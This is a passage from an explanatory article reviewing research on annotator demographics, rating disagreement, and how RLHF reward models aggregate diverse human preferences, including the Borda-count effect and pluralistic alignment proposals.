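Here *n* is the number of past ratings and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same person. Orlikowski and colleagues' models had about 17 past ratings per person. With a ρ of 0.24, roughly the figure for POPQUORN, *w* is 0.84, so the group average gets only 16% of the weight. A gap of 0.3 points between two groups then changes the estimate by about 0.05 points. For a new annotator, *n* is zero and the estimate depends entirely on the group.

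Kumar and colleagues had already found that adjusting Perspective's cut-off score for each person improved its accuracy by 86% on average, while adjusting it for each demographic group improved it by 22%.

The formula covers only general harshness, but groups may react differently to texts about themselves. Orlikowski and colleagues expected demographics to help more with such texts, which made up only some of the comments they studied. Their results therefore don't rule out a benefit on these texts, which matter most to Fleisig and colleagues.

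### Recognizing people by their profiles

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more capable model could learn the link between demographics and ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total. Two of the datasets were POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

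The researchers ran each version 30 times. When the model had learned from an annotator's other ratings, demographics helped a little on all five tasks, and the annotator's identifying number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new to the model, adding demographics to the text barely improved its predictions. Even the best versions were only moderately accurate, scoring around 0.5 or less, where 1 is perfect.

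Demographics improved the model's predictions mainly for annotators whose combination of attributes nobody else shared, and brought no consistent improvement for those with common profiles. POPQUORN's offensiveness data includes 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Black man in his sixties with a college degree. His profile identifies him as an ID number would, so the model can learn his personal habits without learning anything about older Black men in general.

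The result for new annotators is weaker evidence on the offensiveness task, where the model learned from only 183 people, too few to reveal much about small groups. But demographics also made little difference on the sentiment task, even though the model learned from 1,036 people.

### How can all these results be right?

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether information about annotators helps a model that otherwise sees only the text, whereas in 2023 Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographics help a model that has already learned each person's habits. Their results can both be true if demographics provide a rough first guess that a person's own ratings soon replace. This is also consistent with Fleisig and colleagues' report that adding annotators' identities to their demographics cut jury learning's error from 0.81 to 0.61.

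The studies also used different facts about people. The 2023 experiment with shuffled groups left out race, political views and attitudes, while Fleisig and colleagues found that race and an opinion about toxic comments were the most useful single items.

The results for identifying numbers are harder to reconcile. Adding them raised the error of Fleisig and colleagues' model from 0.88 to 0.92. Their data had no identifiers, so they gave a number to each unique set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person, so shared numbers probably explain little of the increase in error. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their model made poor use of a number inserted into text, but numbers in the same form helped Llama 3. Llama 3 is much larger and had more ratings per person to learn from, with an average of at least 29 on every task, compared with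 about 18 for Fleisig and colleagues' model.

Some of the improvement to 0.69, Fleisig and colleagues' best result, may come from recognizing individual annotators. The researchers divided the data by comment, so most annotators in the test probably appeared in the training data as well. With demographics and survey answers combined, over 91% of profiles were unique to one person.

The model with only three facts about each person is better evidence of a general pattern. Its error still fell from 0.88 to 0.79, even though an average of 31 annotators shared each combination of answers. Race and attitudes probably help predict how a new annotator will rate a text. Testing the same model on annotators who were not in its training data would show how much they help.

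### Privacy and clustering

The details that make annotator profiles useful for prediction also create a privacy problem. Someone who knows a few facts about an annotator could find their row in a published dataset and learn their sexual orientation or their opinions on offensive posts. Replacing demographic questions with survey questions makes each answer less sensitive, but enough harmless answers together can still identify someone. Fleisig and colleagues note that in countries that persecute a group, its members may not be safe identifying themselves at all.

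In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cluster annotators by how often each pair agrees, then train a model to predict each cluster's labels. The method uses anonymous identifiers and no demographic data. On the Gab Hate Corpus, their best version scored 73.6 out of 100, compared with 71.9 for the best model of individual annotators.

However, they combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against the original majority label. The method may predict the majority well, but the test doesn't show that it preserves minority views. Without demographic data, a developer also can't tell which cluster, if any, represents the people a text targets.

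### Asking a language model to answer as a group member

Another approach, which needs no further training, is to tell a chatbot to answer as, say, a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree. When Orlikowski and colleagues tried such prompts on a version of Llama 3 in 2025, adding demographics improved politeness predictions by about 3 points out of 100, but made little difference or slightly worsened predictions on the other tasks. With a larger version, adding demographics improved predictions on three tasks and worsened them on two, including offensiveness.

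In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) compared how demographic descriptions and irrelevant details, such as a star sign and a house number, affected GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of POPQUORN's texts. Demographic descriptions shifted the offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o and 0.16 for Claude. Irrelevant details sometimes caused larger shifts, but these followed no consistent pattern. The study measured how much the ratings moved, which doesn't show whether they moved closer to those of people who fit the descriptions.

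When the prompt did not describe an identity, both models' offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators'. A developer who uses a chatbot's default ratings may therefore underrepresent Black people's views, and adding "you are Black" to the prompt has not been shown to fix this.

These models are now old, and newer ones may estimate a group's average better. But even newer models can't work out one person's opinion from four attributes that don't determine it. If a chatbot gives the same answer every time it is asked to answer as a Black woman, it hides the disagreement among Black women. Anyone who wants to use such answers needs to check them against real group members' ratings of the same kind of text.

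A few examples of a person's own judgments may help a model more than their demographics do. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Reddit users would say that someone had behaved badly in a personal conflict. A model given no information about the user scored 56.0 out of 100. Comments in which users mentioned demographics such as age or gender raised the score to 58.6, and the user's five past comments most similar to the new case raised it to 62.6. The improvement is modest. The best model was right 71.4% of the time, while always answering "not at fault" would have been right about 70% of the time.

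## What happens to disagreement when human feedback trains a chatbot?

Most disagreement disappears because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually reduces everyone's preferences to one score per answer. That score can't show whether annotators split into two camps or were merely unsure. Training on different people's feedback produces measurably different models, but it is much less clear that training on a group's feedback produces a model that suits the group.

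### From choices to a reward

In RLHF, annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, or reward, and the chatbot then trains to write answers that score highly. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R is the reward, and exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If a share *p* of choices goes to A, the best-fitting gap is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

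Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well-off. Suppose answer A leaves out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, and answer B includes it. If 70% of students always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, the learned reward for A is higher than the reward for B by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. If the students are instead all alike and each picks A 70% of the time, the gap is the same, because A still gets 70% of the pooled choices. A chatbot that simply maximizes the reward will leave out the grant in both cases.

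Taking a majority vote first makes this worse. A then appears to win every comparison, and the formula pushes the gap up without limit.

The choices also don't show how much each answer matters to people. Suppose we could measure that on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Students | Share | Without the grant (A) | With the grant (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 70% | 8 | 7 |
| Lower-income | 30% | 1 | 9 |
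| Average | | 5.9 | 7.6 |

If most annotators slightly prefer answer A and a few strongly prefer answer B, A can get the higher reward even when B is better on average, because mild and strong preferences count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences can let the people with the most extreme views control the outcome.

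### An accidental voting system

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this pooling ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. With more than two answers, the result can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B averages 1.4 points per annotator and A averages 1.2, so B ranks first even though 60% of annotators prefer A.

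| Answer | Average points per annotator |
|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |
| C | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

B wins, even though 60% prefer A to both B and C. The reward model produces the same order because fitting it makes each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, for a total of 1.4, while A's two 60% win rates total 1.2.

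Here the Borda count helps the minority, who would have hated A. But without C, which nobody ranks first, A would win. The 60% could also make A win by always falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's score to 0.8 points. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but a campaign group rating a public chatbot might.

The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write a vast range of answers and changes as its developer collects more feedback. The Borda result therefore indicates what pooling tends to do but doesn't predict exactly how a particular chatbot will behave.

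### What do annotators disagree about?

Differences in length often play a part when annotators disagree about chatbot answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators had compared or scored each pair of answers. Leaving out the mildest disagreements, annotators were split on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. When the researchers coded samples of these splits by hand, length played a part in 38% of the first dataset's sample and 44% of the second's, formatting in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. In the first dataset, another 20% involved two refusals worded differently.

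Zhang and colleagues didn't compare demographic groups, so their results don't show how much the disagreement depends on identity. A preference for short answers, for example, may have little to do with race or politics. But these splits aren't careless mistakes, and reward models handle them badly. One model scored the better answer an average of 1.57 points higher when annotators agreed and 1.34 points higher when they were sharply split. Using a chatbot as the judge didn't help. In the first dataset, it picked a winner in 74% of the split pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

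### Who thinks a chatbot is unsafe?

Disagreement matters more when people are judging safety. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 people in the US to judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. After the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, the other 104 each answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and other problems. If a person answered "yes" to any question, their rating of that conversation counted as unsafe. Because everyone rated the same conversations, differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse ones.

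The majority and Google's in-house safety experts disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts were stricter on 30% of all conversations, calling them unsafe when the majority had passed them, and more lenient on 4%. This doesn't prove that the majority was wrong. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so they were partly applying their own rules, while the other annotators may have had different ideas of what is harmful.

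Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, reanalyzed these ratings by dividing each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A result above 1 suggests a shared point of view. Looking at one attribute at a time, they found significant results only for race, not for age or gender. When they combined race and gender, white men scored 1.26 and chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, while Asian women scored 0.54, which means they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) also found that race, gender and age interact, and that their effects depend on how harmful the conversation is.

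The sample included only nine white men, however. Their score was one of the few results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many groups at once, but nine people are weak evidence of how white men in general judge chatbots.

### Training on one group's feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences carry over into a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all.

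Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants did. Given the type of statistical model, these percentages probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the difference in points. Politics and race had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. The analysis included annotator intercepts, which avoids the problem that undermined POPQUORN's group differences.

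The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Models trained on women's feedback wrote answers that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' feedback scored higher than those trained on Black participants' by a similar margin.

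The last two results are odd because conservative and Black participants had given *higher* ratings for emotional awareness. Perhaps people who rate most answers highly give a model less information about which ones are better. The scoring may also have contributed. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded the answers, and although its grades matched those of human experts 85% of the time, they may reflect a view of emotional awareness closer to that of liberal or white annotators. The experiment shows that changing the annotators changes the model, but not that white or liberal feedback is better. Nobody asked the groups which model they preferred.

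Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement, again using GPT-4o-mini's scores:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.242 |
| Average for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First annotator's only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | 0.039 |

They conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer, but averaging the ratings, which also erases disagreement about each answer, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. A simpler explanation is that a majority vote discards information about how bad an answer is, by turning ratings of 3, 3 and 5 into a 3, for example. The poor result for unanimous answers may be mostly due to a lack of data, because annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Lower overall toxicity also doesn't mean that the model reflects minority views any better.

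### Does a group's own data serve it best?

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of comments that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as two religions, and asked whether a moderator should treat them the same. They then trained a separate classifier on each demographic group's answers and tested each one on every group's answers.

Training a classifier on a group's own data gave no consistent advantage in predicting that group's answers. On women's answers, the classifier trained on women's data scored 62.0 out of 100 and the one trained on men's data scored 62.7, where 50 is no better than guessing. On non-white annotators' answers, the classifier trained on non-white annotators' data scored 55.6 and the one trained on white annotators' data scored 58.4. On white annotators' answers, the classifier trained on white annotators' data did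 score higher (66.5 against 58.1).

This is weaker evidence against group-specific chatbots than it seems. The classifiers were small, and the groups supplied different amounts of data. The classifiers also predicted what annotators thought the average American would say, because there were too few of the annotators' own opinions to train on. Two groups that disagree with each other may well make similar guesses about the average American.

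Lerner and colleagues then combined the group classifiers' votes with equal weight. The combined vote beat a single classifier trained on everyone's answers for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and was never significantly worse. They suggest that equal weights help groups with few annotators. However, combining classifiers often improves accuracy, so only a comparison with randomly formed groups, like the one Orlikowski and colleagues ran on toxicity ratings, could show how much the demographics contributed.

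### Who were the annotators?

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a voluntary survey of its annotators. The 21 who responded were more likely to be white and American. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the preferences InstructGPT learned included those of the contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room, and the customers whose prompts OpenAI used. The researchers explicitly did not claim that these were the right people. OpenAI replaced these models long ago, so these details don't tell us who rates answers for current chatbots.

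By 2024, alignment researchers were treating the choice of people as a design problem. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to serve people with different values:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
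- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a particular perspective on request.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do.

They also found signs that ordinary alignment training reduces the third kind. They compared models' answers to survey questions with those of real people, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions match. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it for one version of Meta's Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. It barely changed for GPT-3. The increases are what one would expect from training that rewards the preferred answer instead of matching how often people give each answer. These models are old, though, and some uses, such as customer support, may need a chatbot that gives the same answer every time.

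A model can match a population's overall answers perfectly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one of which picks an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. Checking each group separately would catch this error, but dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer answers for each one.

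### What could developers do instead?

Recruiting more representative annotators helps if a group is underrepresented, as lower-income students might be among the admissions company's customers, but it doesn't help a group that is a minority in the population, because even a perfectly representative sample with a 70/30 split gives A the higher reward. It's also hard to know which kinds of diversity matter. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest giving priority to race and gender over age for the DICES conversations, but age and region mattered in a dataset of offensive posts rated by people in 21 countries.

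**Developers can learn a separate reward for each group or person** and then choose how to combine them. In the admissions example, mentioning the grant scores higher on average when lower-income students make up more than about 11% of the total. If they make up 5%, leaving it out scores higher on average (7.65 against 7.10), but a rule that protects the worst-off group still favors mentioning it. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that moves gradually from one rule to the other, but someone has to choose the setting.

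The main objection is that separate rewards need a lot of data from each group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that may help by adapting to a group or a user from little information. Comparing rewards between groups is harder. If every lower-income student prefers B, Bradley–Terry gives B an unlimited lead within that group, whether the grant would change their lives or save them ten dollars. Ratings give some information about how strong a preference is, but one group's 9 may not mean the same as another's.

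**Predict the spread of opinions.** Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer an average reward μ and a spread σ, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. One pair of answers can't reveal the spread, because a small gap with little spread predicts the same 70% as a large gap with a lot of spread. The model has to infer it from many comparisons. This requires no demographic data, but it also doesn't show *who* disagrees.

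The method also isn't very accurate yet. Given one pair that split annotators and one that didn't, Zhang and colleagues' best version would pick the split pair about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. A developer who finds a split still has to decide what the chatbot should say.

One option is to let users steer the model. A student could tell the chatbot about their family's income and get advice that fits. Sorensen and colleagues worry most that the model will stereotype people by their group. Developers must also decide which perspectives to refuse. Steering depends on users knowing what to ask for, and a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't know to ask about it.

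Unlike a toxicity label, a chatbot's answer can include more than one view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train a single small model to give such answers. In the admissions example, adding one sentence about the grant would barely inconvenience the higher-income students. Contested questions are harder, because someone must decide which views are reasonable, and giving a fringe view equal space creates false balance. Covering every view also makes answers longer, and length is already one of the things annotators disagree about most.
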